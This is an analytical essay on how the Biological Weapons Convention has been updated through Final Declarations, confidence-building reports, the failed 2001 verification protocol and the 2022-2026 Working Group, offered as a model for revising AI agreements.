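# The Biological Weapons Convention's Review Conferences and Annual Meetings as a Model for Updating AI Agreements

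## The treaty and its first Review Conferences, 1972 to 1991

The Biological Weapons Convention, a 1972 treaty, bans a whole class of weapons. Its members have tried to keep it current for half a century and have never amended it. Agreements on artificial intelligence will also need updating, and faster, so people who work on them look to the Convention as a precedent. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) uses it as one of five case studies for AI governance, and one draft AI treaty cites its review clause. How well has the Convention's way of updating worked, and which parts are worth copying?

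The Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975. Nearly every country now belongs. The Lieber Institute's *Biological Weapons* (2026) gives 189 states parties, or countries bound by the treaty, while the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) counts 190. Unlike the later ban on chemical weapons, the Convention has no permanent organisation that sends inspectors into member countries. Its staff is an Implementation Support Unit inside the United Nations, which had three people when *Preparing for Success at the Ninth Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Review* (Revill, Borrie and colleagues, 2021) described it. The unit ceases to exist if the states parties fail to renew its mandate. A government that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations under Article V or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI.

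### A ban by purpose

Article I forbids states parties to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep germs and toxins in kinds or amounts with "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It also bans weapons and delivery equipment designed to use them for hostile purposes. The article does not list specific pathogens. A vaccine maker may keep anthrax strains in a freezer, but an army breaches the article if it grows the same bacterium by the tank and can point to no peaceful use for that much of it.

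This rule is called the general purpose criterion. Because it tests purpose instead of listing banned agents, it does not go out of date when someone makes a new organism. It has other weaknesses, which the Soviet Union was already exploiting when the first Review Conference met.

### Amendment and review

Under Article XI, any state party may propose an amendment. It takes effect once a majority of states parties have accepted it, but only for the states that accepted. Each remaining state stays under the old text until it accepts the amendment. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN disarmament office, wrongly implies that 95 governments could bind the other 94. An amendment that passed would split the membership into two groups with different obligations, and the state whose conduct prompted it could decline to accept it. The states parties have never adopted an amendment.

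The treaty also requires only one Review Conference, not one every five years as the same summary states. Article XII calls for a conference in Geneva five years after entry into force, or sooner if a majority asks, to review how the Convention is working and take account of relevant new science. *Preparing for the BTWC Sixth Review Conference in 2006* (Pearson and Sims, 2005) describes how the later conferences came about. In 1980 the delegations disagreed widely on whether to meet again. After hard bargaining they agreed that a majority could call a second conference between 1985 and 1990, but they did not settle on 1986 until late 1984. The second conference provided for a third by 1991. The third provided for a fourth by 1996 and recommended meeting at least every five years after that. The 2011 conference turned this recommendation into a decision.

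Article XII guarantees only one Review Conference, and the five-year cycle has continued because each conference has renewed it. An AI treaty that copied the article word for word would therefore guarantee only one review.

States parties have kept to the schedule of review conferences better than they have followed the instruction to take account of new science. Revill and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the Convention as diplomats or officials, write that the states parties have "never really undertaken a systematic in-depth review" of it at these conferences. The scientific material available to them was poor. For the first conference, the preparatory committee asked the three depositary governments, which hold the treaty's official papers, to write a background paper, and invited other states to comment. Later conferences relied on whatever papers governments chose to send.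 Pearson (2001) reports in *New Scientific and Technological Developments of Relevance to the Fifth Review Conference* that seven states sent papers for the 1996 conference. These included eleven pages from Britain and a single line from Finland reporting that it had made no relevant developments. Forman, Stevance and Popovici (2025), in *Strengthening science and technology under the Biological Weapons Convention*, found much the same pattern decades later, with states relying on ad hoc panels and a handful of national papers instead of a standing advisory body.

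### Consensus, and the vote nobody calls

The conferences decide by consensus, so a text passes if no state present objects. A delegation that dislikes a paragraph can let it pass by not objecting. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on these meetings since 2006, explains in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that delegations rarely get everything they want, and that they reach agreement when each judges that a package's gains outweigh its losses. A single delegation that judges otherwise can block the whole package.

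The written rules allow substantive decisions without consensus. Under Rule 28 of the *Rules of Procedure of the Conference*, a simple majority settles procedural questions. On matters of substance, delegates must first exhaust every effort at consensus. If a matter still comes up for a vote, the president must put the vote off for 48 hours and keep looking for general agreement. A proposal then needs two thirds of the yes and no votes, including votes from at least half plus one of the participating states. Seventy-eight states parties came to Geneva in 1991. If all of them had voted yes or no under this rule, 52 could have carried a proposal over the objections of 26.

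No such vote had taken place by 2021, when Revill and colleagues asked veterans of the process about it. Most of them advised against voting because it could backfire and divide the membership. Nicholas Sims, the Convention's leading historian, was more willing to vote if nothing else would produce progress. The timetable also makes a vote difficult, because a president can hardly declare every effort exhausted before the last day, which is too late for the 48 hours required before a vote.

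A more basic problem with voting on the texts these conferences produce is that a shared interpretation of a treaty is valuable because everyone shares it. If 52 states had voted for an interpretation of Article I and 26 against, the result would have recorded that a third of those voting read the treaty differently. This argument is weaker for practical business such as budgets, staff or the creation of an expert panel, where a majority decision would still get the work done. The states parties have nonetheless used consensus for such business too. The mandate of the Working Group they set up in 2022 requires it to adopt its report by consensus, according to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025).

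### Updating by declaration

Because amendment was so unattractive, the early conferences updated the Convention by discussing it. Each ended with a Final Declaration that went through the treaty article by article. Diplomats use the term "additional understanding" for a passage that interprets a provision or gives guidance on how to carry it out. According to Pearson, a Review Conference changes none of the prohibitions or obligations, but it adds to the states parties' agreement on what they mean. That agreement grew quickly at first, and the declaration went from five pages in 1980 to ten in 1986 and fifteen in 1991, plus a 23-page annex.

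In 1980 the conference said only that Article I had proved "sufficiently comprehensive to have covered recent scientific and technological developments", which did not settle how it applied to particular substances, such as synthetic variants of known toxins. Suppose a chemist in the early 1980s had made a molecule that acted like saxitoxin, the shellfish poison, but had a few atoms changed and had never been produced by any organism. A government could have argued that the molecule was an ordinary chemical and so outside the Convention, and no treaty then in force banned making chemical weapons. Article I covers toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", but that wording applies only if the molecule counts as a toxin.

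The Second Review Conference closed the gap in September 1986 by declaring that the Convention covers toxins of microbial, animal or vegetable nature, whether or not they are proteins, and "their synthetically produced analogues". The same declaration listed genetic engineering among the fields causing apprehension and affirmed that Article I applies to all such developments. In 1991 the delegates repeated the point about genetic engineering. The Third BWC Review Conference's *Final Document* (1992) also widened the 1986 description of agents from "artificially created" to "created or altered", which covers a natural germ that somebody has modified.

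No parliament had to ratify any of this, and no state could stay behind under an older version. Nor did it take full attendance, since only 63 of the 103 states parties at the time came to the 1986 conference that agreed to it. Later conferences used the same method to fill larger gaps in the treaty. Article I does not mention the use of biological weapons, because the negotiators did not want to duplicate the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which already banned their use in war. Subsequent Review Conferences, as the Lieber Institute notes, read the ban on use into Article I anyway. By the time of the Seventh BWC Review Conference in 2011, delegates also had a catch-all understanding that Article I applies to all relevant developments in the life sciences and other sciences.

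### The yearly reports

The 1986 conference also started a scheme of confidence-building measures, modelled on agreements that European states had been making about their armies. Each state party was to report regularly on matters that might otherwise look suspicious, such as its high-containment laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. Experts met in Geneva from 31 March to 15 April 1987 to settle what the reports should contain, and in 1991 the states parties expanded the programme, again without amending the treaty.

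Many governments never reported regularly. By late November 2022, 95 of the 184 member states had sent the Implementation Support Unit their reports for that year, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth BWC Review Conference* (2022). That was the highest number since the first round in 1987. The early reports were also hard to consult. Before the 1991 conference, the preparatory committee recommended that the UN's compilation of them be left untranslated and that only two copies be printed per state party, so delegations had to read each report in its original language.

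Even a full set of reports would have had a plain weakness: each government describes itself, and nobody has the job of checking.

### Future-proof in scope

*The INTENT Framework*, a November 2025 paper for NTI by Bijl, Cürük and Ding, called the Convention's definition "resilient and future-proof". It argues that gene drives, automated laboratories and pathogens designed with AI all involve biological agents, so the ban covers them when their purpose is hostile, whatever the technique. This is largely right about the ban's scope. Genetic engineering had barely begun when the negotiators wrote Article I, and the later declarations could confirm that the article covered it without changing the text.

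Bijl and colleagues themselves report one case that weakens the claim. In 1996 Cuba accused the United States of dropping a crop pest, the insect *Thrips palmi*, from an aircraft. At the meetings that followed, Denmark and the Netherlands held that the Convention does not cover insects. A test of purpose can separate peaceful from hostile uses of a biological agent, but it cannot settle whether an insect counts as one.

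The word "future-proof" is misleading when applied to compliance. The Soviet Union, one of the Convention's three depositary governments, ran a secret biological weapons programme while it was a party. In 1979 there was an anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, which the United States and others found suspicious. The First Review Conference met the following March and put off specific concerns about Sverdlovsk until the text of its Final Declaration was agreed, in order to save the declaration. In 1986 the United States accused the Soviet Union of making toxin weapons and using them in Laos, Kampuchea and Afghanistan, which the Soviet delegation strenuously denied. By February 1991 the official US position was that the Soviet Union had maintained an offensive programme since the 1930s and was still violating the Convention. The Harvard biochemist Matthew Meselson quotes that finding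 from a report by President George Bush to Congress.

Seven months later, the Third Review Conference elected the Soviet Union by acclamation as one of its twenty vice-presidents. In its Final Declaration, the conference expressed concern at statements by some states that compliance was "subject to grave doubt in certain cases". The declaration named no country, and probably could not have, because it required consensus and the accused state could have blocked it.

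The Soviet delegation joined the 1986 consensus that Article I covered genetic engineering, but the work continued at home, so the definition was not the problem. Consultations depended on Soviet cooperation, and the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council. Wasil and colleagues point out that defectors exposed the programme, and fault the Convention for relying on what states report about themselves.

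The general purpose criterion also makes compliance harder to check, because inspectors cannot simply look for items on a list. If they find a fermenter and a freezer of pathogens, they have to work out what these are for. Bijl and colleagues accept this, and call the difficulty of proving intent, with the resulting lack of verification, the treaty's critical weakness. They propose scoring laboratories from 1 to 4 on technical risk, executive oversight, negligence and transparency, and treating missing safeguards as a sign of danger without having to prove a motive. This might well catch sloppy laboratories, but it looks less promising against a disciplined secret programme, partly because they suggest averaging the scores. A site with excellent containment, firm management and tidy paperwork that refused all outside scrutiny would score 1, 1, 1 and 4. Its average of 1.75 would be closer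 to "likely peaceful" than to any category that calls for an investigation.

At their 1991 conference, the states parties knew they had no way to check on one another. They appointed a group of government experts to examine possible verification measures, starting on 30 March 1992. The negotiations that grew out of the group's work collapsed in 2001.

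## A failed protocol and the annual meetings that followed, 1991 to 2021

The experts appointed in 1991 met four times in Geneva in 1992 and 1993, chaired by the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth. They had to list ways to find out whether a state was breaking Article I and judge how well each would work. The Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts' *Report* (1993) covers 21 measures. Some can be done from outside a country, such as satellite surveillance or reading its scientific publications. Others put inspectors inside a plant to interview staff, take samples or audit records. The experts agreed that no single measure could show whether a state was complying, but that some combinations could provide useful information. They also heard about two trial inspections, one by the Netherlands and Canada at a large vaccine plant and one by Britain at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. The three governments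 reported that the access given had not compromised commercial secrets.

The 1991 conference had decided that if a majority of states parties asked for a conference on the experts' report, the depositary governments had to call one, so no single government could block it. A majority did ask, according to the BWC Special Conference of September 1994, which set up a negotiating body called the Ad Hoc Group. *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination* (Dando and Whitby, 2024) reprints part of the group's mandate. The group was to draft proposals for a legally binding instrument, including "possible verification measures", which had to be reliable but also "as non-intrusive as possible".

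Negotiators worked on the protocol from 1995. By 2001 their draft was 343 pages long and had many square brackets, which mark disputed wording. Tóth, who also chaired these negotiations, replaced it with his own 218-page compromise.

His draft protocol would have given the Convention most of what it lacked. Each member would have had to declare its most relevant laboratories and plants. A permanent organisation would have visited randomly selected declared sites, followed up declarations that looked wrong, and investigated suspicious outbreaks or facilities. Members would also have had to pass criminal laws against biological weapons and control transfers of dangerous materials.

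### The American refusal and the reply

By 25 July 2001, more than 50 of the roughly 55 states taking part had backed Tóth's text as the basis for a deal. That day, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States could not support it "even with changes".

His main argument, in the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), was that biology cannot be inspected like chemistry. Only a limited number of recognisable plants make the ingredients of chemical weapons. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty that many delegations took as their model, can therefore list these plants and visit them regularly, and any plant missing from the list is suspicious. The United States alone had thousands of relevant biological facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, and the list kept changing. Under the protocol, governments would declare an almost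 random subset of these, and inspectors would visit a random sample of that subset, mostly in countries unlikely to be cheating. Mahley thought such visits had almost no chance of exposing a guilty site but could reveal trade secrets and American biodefence work at innocent ones. He also objected that some delegations wanted to use the protocol to dissolve export controls. According to Whitehair and Brugger's *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, a State Department official put the number of problems at 37.

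The protocol's defenders answered within weeks. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, called the decision "a huge mistake". They pointed out that the Convention alone provided for no visits or facility investigations, so the protocol was almost bound to add something. American sites would receive at most seven visits a year. Declarations would not have to include commercial secrets, and the safeguards for such secrets were stronger than those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States had accepted that convention, which already exposed some of the same drug companies to inspection. They also noted that the United States had submitted about 16 of the more than 450 working papers, against 44 from Britain and 78 from South Africa.

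Mahley had the stronger argument about detection, since a government with a secret programme would not declare it, and a random visit to a declared vaccine plant would not find it. The defenders did not really claim otherwise. Dando and Whitby quote a July 2001 paper in which the same Bradford University project described the aim as openness that would build confidence over time. But Mahley's case against random visits did not rebut the case for a power to investigate a particular suspect site, and his worry about trade secrets was hard to reconcile with the trial inspections of the early 1990s. Two trials are not many, though, and the governments that ran them wanted inspections to work.

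In reflections from 2010 that Dando and Whitby reproduce, Mahley conceded that the protocol was never a priority for senior American leaders. He wrote that American agencies did enough homework to find fault with other countries' proposals, but not enough to offer alternatives. Consensus rules make that position easy to hold, since a state can block a text without having a better one.

It is unclear whether the protocol would have succeeded without the American refusal. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated biological weapons policy at President Clinton's National Security Council, wrote that the Clinton administration would have embraced it. Secretary of State Colin Powell thought that administration would probably have rejected it, as its successor did. Some other delegations may also have been glad of an excuse to let the protocol fail. Dando and Whitby remark that several states that had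 seemed to stall during the talks became keen advocates of verification once the talks had collapsed.

Pearson and colleagues urged the remaining governments to go ahead without the United States by taking the text to the UN General Assembly. The text needed 65 ratifications to enter into force, and they expected these to take at least four years, which would leave time to persuade Washington to support it. Most countries were unwilling even to continue the talks. The negotiating group then failed to agree on a report of its work because delegations disagreed over whether to blame the United States, even indirectly.

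### A Review Conference in two halves

The Fifth Review Conference opened on 19 November 2001 with Tóth as president, weeks after letters containing anthrax had killed people in the United States. *The Resumed Fifth BTWC Review Conference* (Pearson and Sims, 2002) records that on 7 December, the last scheduled day, he told reporters the draft Final Declaration was 95 per cent complete. That afternoon the American delegation presented a paper it had not shown its allies, proposing annual meetings in exchange for ending the Ad Hoc Group and its mandate. SWP, a German research institute, describes the proposal as a shock to everybody in the room. The conference adjourned for a year.

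*Waiting for Godot or Saving The Show?* (Chevrier, 2002) reports that in September 2002 the United States told its allies it wanted the resumed session to last at most a day and to decide only to hold another Review Conference in 2006. The allies objected, and Tóth drafted a compromise that provided for three years of meetings. He submitted it on Monday 11 November. The Americans reportedly insisted that nobody change any of the text, and on Thursday the delegates adopted it unchanged, mainly because none of them wanted to be blamed for a second failure.

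The members kept the Ad Hoc Group's mandate formally alive, though nobody has used it since. They lost the nearly finished declaration, including agreed wording on disease surveillance and broad agreement on improving the confidence-building measures. A year after the anthrax letters, this became the first Review Conference not to restate the members' determination to exclude the use of biological weapons.

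In place of binding verification, the states parties got a programme of talks. Under the Fifth Review Conference's *Final Document* (2002), each year would have a two-week Meeting of Experts followed by a one-week Meeting of States Parties. Their job was "to discuss, and promote common understanding and effective action on" set topics:

- 2003: national laws against biological weapons, and the security of dangerous pathogens
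- 2004: responses to alleged attacks, and disease surveillance
- 2005: codes of conduct for scientists

The experts would write factual reports, both meetings would reach any conclusions by consensus, and decisions on further action would wait for the 2006 Review Conference. In an early critique, the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, warned that such rules were ideal for anyone who wanted to obstruct even modest progress.

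Chevrier notes that the topics were a subset of those the United States had proposed in November 2001. Pearson and colleagues had predicted that any new American proposals would be "dead on arrival". Fifteen months after that prediction, all the member states adopted some of them, because they were the only available proposals that the United States would not block.

### Codes of conduct, from proposal to text

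The topic for 2005, codes of conduct for scientists, shows what these meetings could produce. On 1 November 2001, President George W. Bush had called for a code of ethics for bioscientists with "universal recognition". *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2002) lists this as one of seven proposals. Delegates at the Review Conference that month drafted a passage suggesting what a code might include, such as a statement that scientists would not work on microorganisms or toxins for hostile purposes. The conference never adopted the declaration containing that passage, and the subject was left until 2005.

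The experts met in June 2005. UNODA counts 82 states parties at the meeting, along with 23 scientific, professional, academic and industry bodies that joined the open sessions as guests. *The Biological and Toxin Weapons* (2013), published in Science in Parliament, explains that the states parties neither aimed nor expected to negotiate or adopt a code that year.

In November the chairman, the British ambassador John Freeman, condensed the discussion into a seven-page document, the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Synthesis of Considerations, Lessons, Perspectives, Recommendations, Conclusions and Proposals* (2005). Some of its suggestions were strict. Codes might require scientists to refuse weapons work and report abuse, and might also protect those who reported it and set sanctions for offenders. They might also single out risky kinds of research, such as making microbes more virulent or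 "synthesising pathogens".

Then 87 states parties met from 5 to 9 December to discuss codes of conduct. UN Geneva's *States Parties to Biological Weapons Convention Conclude Meeting* (2005) lists the qualities they thought important: codes should be compatible with national law, simple, relevant, "sufficiently broad in scope" and regularly reviewed. Nobody objected to these qualities, presumably because there was little in them to dispute. The states parties encouraged voluntary codes and left the details to scientists, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Agree to Pursue Bio Codes of Conduct*.

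A year later, the Sixth Review Conference recognised in its Final Declaration that codes could raise awareness and called on governments to encourage them. This text, adopted five years after Bush's proposal, was less specific about what a code should contain than the passage lost in 2001. Codes returned to the agenda in 2008 and 2018.

### Three more programmes

The 2006 conference resumed the Convention's ordinary business, adopting the first Final Declaration in ten years and a second programme of meetings, for 2007 to 2010. *New Hope after the Sixth Review Conference of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2007) calls the conference's aims "deliberately modest". The Arms Control Association reported that the president, Masood Khan of Pakistan, started with eleven possible topics and removed those that lacked consensus. The meetings covered national implementation in 2007 and laboratory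 safety and oversight in 2008, then disease surveillance and help for countries under attack. They had the same mandate as the previous programme, as the Acronym Institute observes. The expert meeting shrank from two weeks to one, and the Sixth Review Conference's *Final Document* (2006) allots it five days in August 2007.

The lasting change was the Implementation Support Unit, which prepares the meetings and collects the yearly confidence-building reports. Before the unit was created, the Convention had no staff of its own between conferences. The unit's officials remember what delegates agreed at the last meeting and can send the papers to new delegations.

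In 2011 the Seventh Review Conference renewed the programme for 2012 to 2015. The BWC Meeting of Experts' *Report the Meeting of Experts* (2012) quotes the conference's decision "to retain previous structures". The conference did change the agenda, making science and technology, cooperation between members, and national implementation standing items to be discussed every year instead of once in a cycle. Scientists now had a regular slot, though in a five-day meeting that also covered several other subjects.

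The Eighth Review Conference, in November 2016, could not agree on a new programme. It settled for annual meetings, the first to open on 4 December 2017 and last no more than five days. According to the BWC's *Report of the Meeting of States Parties* (2017), that meeting was to seek consensus on what to do until the next Review Conference. This was an admission of failure but also a useful fallback, because it let states return to the question after one year instead of five. A background paper by the BWC Implementation Support Unit records that the 2017 meeting reached consensus on a programme for 2018 to 2020.

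The new programme replaced the single expert meeting with five, held one after another each summer, each with its own chair. They covered cooperation, science, national implementation, assistance after an attack, and strengthening the Convention as an institution. The fifth meeting's topics included possible additional legal measures, which put binding obligations back on an official agenda 17 years after Mahley's speech. The pandemic delayed the 2020 meetings until 2021.

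### What the meetings were good for

Dando and Whitby conclude that "two decades have been wasted". This is fair on compliance, since the states parties had no more means of checking on one another in 2021 than in 2001, but it is too harsh on the other work of those two decades.

The meetings made officials look up their own obligations. After the first expert meeting, in August 2003, participants at a seminar run by the BioWeapons Prevention Project, a network of non-governmental groups, reported that several governments now better understood what the Convention required of them at home. This mattered because the Convention does not bind private citizens until each country passes a law, so someone in each government has to know that a law is needed. The meetings also brought scientists and diplomats together each year and let governments copy one another's laboratory rules without negotiating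 them.

It is harder to say how many laws resulted from the meetings. In 2004 the UN Security Council separately ordered every country to legislate against the spread of biological weapons, so a law passed in 2006 may have had little to do with the meetings in Geneva. CBW Events described many states parties as still having incomplete national measures in 2022. The meetings could only recommend the criminal laws that the protocol would have made compulsory.

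### From the laboratory to an agreed text

The programmes were also supposed to help the Convention keep up with science, but they were slow to address synthetic biology. In July 2002 Eckard Wimmer's group at Stony Brook University in New York announced that it had built infectious poliovirus from scratch, using DNA ordered by mail. Four months later the states parties fixed their topics for the next three years and did not include synthetic biology. Freeman's paper of November 2005 mentioned the synthesis of pathogens as one example in a list, but the qualities the states parties agreed that December name no field of research. In December 2006, four years and five months after Wimmer's announcement, the Sixth Review Conference reaffirmed the earlier understandings of Article I, which cover synthetic poliovirus without mentioning it.

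The delay was longer for genome editing. Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues described the CRISPR-Cas9 method of cutting DNA at a chosen point in June 2012. Delegates could raise it under the standing science item, but it did not become a set topic for an expert meeting until August 2018, more than six years later. The annual meeting that December reached no consensus on the experts' work. The next Review Conference ended in December 2022 without a Final Declaration, so it added no agreed understanding of what the technique meant for the Convention, ten and a half years after the discovery.

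The ban itself still applied, because the states parties had read it since 1986 as covering artificially created agents. But they were late to settle, or never settled, the questions that a ban on hostile purposes leaves open, such as whether companies selling DNA should screen their orders or which experiments need outside review. Governments still supplied little material. Forman and colleagues count only twelve states parties, plus the Non-Aligned Movement as a group, that submitted papers on science or scientific advice between the 2016 and 2022 Review Conferences. But the timetable would have slowed even a well-informed membership, because a discovery made just after the topics were fixed could wait years to be discussed, and any one delegation could then keep it out of the conclusions.

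The United States had ended the protocol talks, but at the 2021 annual meeting its under secretary of state Bonnie Jenkins proposed a working group to look at further measures, including some that could "enhance assurance of compliance".

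## The Working Group and its draft report, 2022 to 2026

The Ninth Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 28 November to 16 December 2022, created a working group of the kind Jenkins had proposed a year earlier. The group was the conference's main result, because delegates could reach agreement only by removing most of the other proposed content.

### Deletion and deferral

A committee of the conference had spent most of its eleven meetings reviewing the Convention article by article. On the last morning the president, the Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini, asked whether delegates accepted the text recording that review. CBW Events' *The closing of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023) describes minutes of silence, a "consensus blinking game", until Russia said it could not accept the text. That afternoon Bencini dropped the text of the review, and at 18:14 the conference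 adopted the rest of the document. Guthrie calls this "consensus by deletion". There was also "consensus by deferral", because delegates left the hardest decisions to the new group.

The Final Document has no Final Declaration, the part in which earlier conferences recorded their additional understandings of each article. *The Final Document of the Review Conference and some reflections* (CBW Events, 2023) lists other losses from the text: the overarching political statement, all detail on how scientific advice would work, and an endorsement of the Tianjin guidelines on codes of conduct for scientists. Russia had made accusations against the United States over US-funded laboratories in Ukraine, and Guthrie could not see what wording on complaints to the Security Council both sides would have accepted.

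Only the Fifth Review Conference had ended this way before. The earlier understandings still stand, but the latest Final Declaration dates from 2016, and old questions have come back. In December 2025 Iran argued that new biological developments with a significant chemical side belong under the Chemical Weapons Convention alone. That position is hard to reconcile with the 1986 understanding on synthetic toxins. Guthrie points out that if chemical weapons officials applied the same reasoning to the biological side of such developments, neither treaty would cover them.

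### Sixty days and one package

The BWC Review Conference's *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022) gives the Working Group 15 days of substantive meetings a year from 2023 to 2026, or 60 in all. Its task is to recommend measures, "including possible legally-binding measures", on seven topics:

- international cooperation and assistance
- science and technology
- confidence-building and transparency
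- compliance and verification
- national implementation
- help for states under biological attack
- the Convention's institutions and finances

The Working Group must also design two standing mechanisms, one for scientific advice and one for cooperation. The conference urged the group to finish by the end of 2025 and required it to report to the Tenth Review Conference, due no later than 2027.

The cooperation mechanism stems from Article X, which promises members the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful uses of biology. Many governments regard this exchange as what they gain from the treaty. A promise to do more on Article X was key to the 2022 agreement, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), and since then neither mechanism has had much chance of adoption without the other. Drafters have reordered paragraphs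 so that the two match. A proposed follow-on group on verification is part of the same package.

Packages like this make consensus possible, because a government that cares little about scientific advice may accept it in return for laboratory training. But they also delay every item until the slowest one is settled, so delegates who broadly agreed on a panel of scientists had to wait for others to decide who could pay into a development fund.

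### The halt of December 2024

By late 2024 many delegations wanted to adopt the two mechanisms early, at a Special Conference in 2025. A majority of states parties can call one, as they did in 1994. On 8 December the Working Group's chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, issued a draft decision for the conference to adopt. Four days later, on the second-to-last evening of the session, Russia stopped the plan by announcing an interpretation of the group's mandate that the plan's supporters did not share. The session ended without delegations trying to adopt a routine report of its proceedings.

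Thirty-nine states, including the United States, set out their own interpretation in a working paper. They could perhaps have gathered a majority to call the conference anyway, but by past practice it could not have concluded anything without consensus.

CBW Events distinguishes between the two governments that have blocked agreement in recent years. Iran has objected to the substance of proposals and has weakened the results of both the 2016 and 2022 Review Conferences. Russia has seemed to use procedure to prevent discussion of substance. In 2023, 2024 and 2025 it objected to the terms on which observers could attend the annual Meeting of States Parties. As a result, none of the three meetings could adopt its rules, and each did only the minimum needed to keep the process going. The 2025 meeting was scheduled for three days but closed on the first.

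### A draft in colours

Meyer tried again in 2025 with a "rolling text", a working draft that he revised as comments came in. By December it had become a 29-page draft report, and delegates began to read it aloud paragraph by paragraph. On the third day, they debated for six hours and got through about a page and a half. When the week ended, they had reached page 21 and agreed on about half the text.

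The draft that came out of this session used colour to show what delegates had accepted. Green marked text agreed in a formal meeting, and yellow marked text agreed only in informal talks. Text without colour was still open, and square brackets enclosed wording that some delegates had proposed and others had refused. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) puts the coloured share at roughly 60 per cent when the February 2026 session opened and 75 per cent when it closed. By the end of the August session it was 93.5 per cent.

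Even the green text is not yet binding. Delegates agree to it *ad referendum*, which means that they accept a paragraph on the assumption that they will later accept the whole document. For example, a government that agrees to a weak sentence on export controls because the package also contains a cooperation fund can withdraw its agreement if the fund is dropped. If the Working Group adopts the report, a Review Conference must still decide on it and may well reopen the wording.

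The percentage measures the amount of text, so it is a poor guide to how hard the rest will be to settle. In August Meyer set aside three subjects on which delegations were far apart and had them work on everything else. *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*, a UN transcript made by speech recognition, shows how this affected the figures. On 18 August delegates reached a paragraph on renewing the science mechanism's mandate. The argument was about the words "by consensus", whose status Meyer had put off for later. Russia was willing to accept the rest, so the whole paragraph turned green except for those two words.

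Some delegations also withheld agreement on text they did not object to. Russia refused to mark several paragraphs on the science mechanism green (agreed) until another delegation released paragraph 16 of the first annex. In the February draft, paragraph 16 covered possible legally binding verification measures.

### The questions left open

Meyer had set aside the role of consensus, the powers of the annual meeting, and sanctions. A few delegations want the new bodies to take every decision by consensus, and CBW Events noted that these included governments that had recently blocked consensus. Others fear this would build a veto into bodies that do not exist yet. In December 2025, Meyer told delegates that "consensus here is not a veto" and, at Canada's suggestion, began to disregard any amendment that only one delegation supported.

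States disagree over whether the annual meeting may take decisions between Review Conferences. Russia, Iran and Cuba resisted an American proposal in August to send the scientists' reports to the annual meeting. Russia argued that Article XII assigns the review of new science to the Review Conference. But the 2016 Review Conference had left a decision of this kind to the next annual meeting. One participant asked why the same states, often sitting in the same room, could be trusted with decisions only once every five years.

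The dispute over sanctions is older. Some importing countries want to be able to challenge a refusal to export equipment to them, while exporters insist on deciding for themselves what might help a weapons programme. Cuba submitted a paper to the 2022 conference arguing that the American embargo violates Article X. In August, India and Norway led the search for wording. They secured agreement on one paragraph by having it recall what earlier Review Conferences had accepted, though part of it remained unresolved.

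All sides accept that a new open-ended group should study verification, but they disagree about what to verify. In February the United States wanted to limit the work to Article I and to Article II, which requires states to destroy any biological weapons they hold. Many delegations wanted a wider scope, and some wanted to include the promises in Article X. In August the United States also raised questions about the phrase "legally-binding", and India asked that any arrangement apply to all members in an "equal and non-discriminatory manner". The previous November, China had declared its support for a binding protocol. A compromise reached on the last day of the August session used wording from Article I and settled most of the remaining points about the group's agenda.

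The United States objected in August to the cooperation fund accepting money from donors that are not states parties. Its position would exclude the European Union, and every other delegation that spoke favoured a wider pool of donors. The Netherlands warned that it was unlikely to contribute if the EU could not. India pointed out that it had already compromised, since the fund was originally meant to draw on compulsory contributions and now relies on voluntary ones.

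CBW Events names only Iran and Russia as objecting to the general direction of the talks in the recent sessions. On particular points, however, the United States was often the holdout. It alone refused wording on gender balance and fair geographical representation among the scientists. It had championed the Tianjin guidelines in 2022, but declined to endorse them in December 2025 and proposed deleting the reference to them in August 2026. China had wanted the group to "endorse" the guidelines and would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge", while Iran suggested "take note".

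Delegates also change over a four-year negotiation. Before the 2022 conference, several organisations had taught diplomats how scientific advice works. Guthrie thought that by February 2026 perhaps only a handful of those diplomats were still taking part.

### How the science mechanism would work

The mechanism would have two standing bodies. Every state party could nominate one expert to the Review Group, which would meet for four days a year and make a first assessment of each topic. A smaller Reporting Committee of up to 25 scientists would then study the same topics in more depth, in two three-day meetings a year. Its members would come from universities, industry and defence laboratories and would serve as individuals, not as representatives of the governments that nominated them. The draft also allows temporary working groups for problems that need specialists. The version before the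 BWC Working Group in October 2025 limited these groups to 15 members each.

The Review Conference would appoint the committee. In February, delegates increasingly favoured having the mechanism's chair draw up a list from the nominations, which the conference would then adopt as a whole. Dividing seats by region is awkward because the Convention still uses three regional groups from the Cold War, and in 2022 Russia left the Eastern group to form its own.

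The Review Conference would set the topics, and the states parties could approve others between conferences. AI looks like an obvious early candidate. Meyer opened the August session by citing reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature.

Delegates argued hardest over the reports. One version would have sent the committee's annual reports to the Review Conference, which meets every five years. The British delegate objected that saving up five annual reports would seriously undermine their value, and Singapore, Panama and Germany also wanted yearly reporting. Under the compromise reached on 19 August, the Review Group reports to the states parties every year and the Review Conference receives a five-year compilation. Under the October draft, both bodies would adopt their reports by consensus but include minority views, so a single dissenting scientist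 could record an objection without having to block the report.

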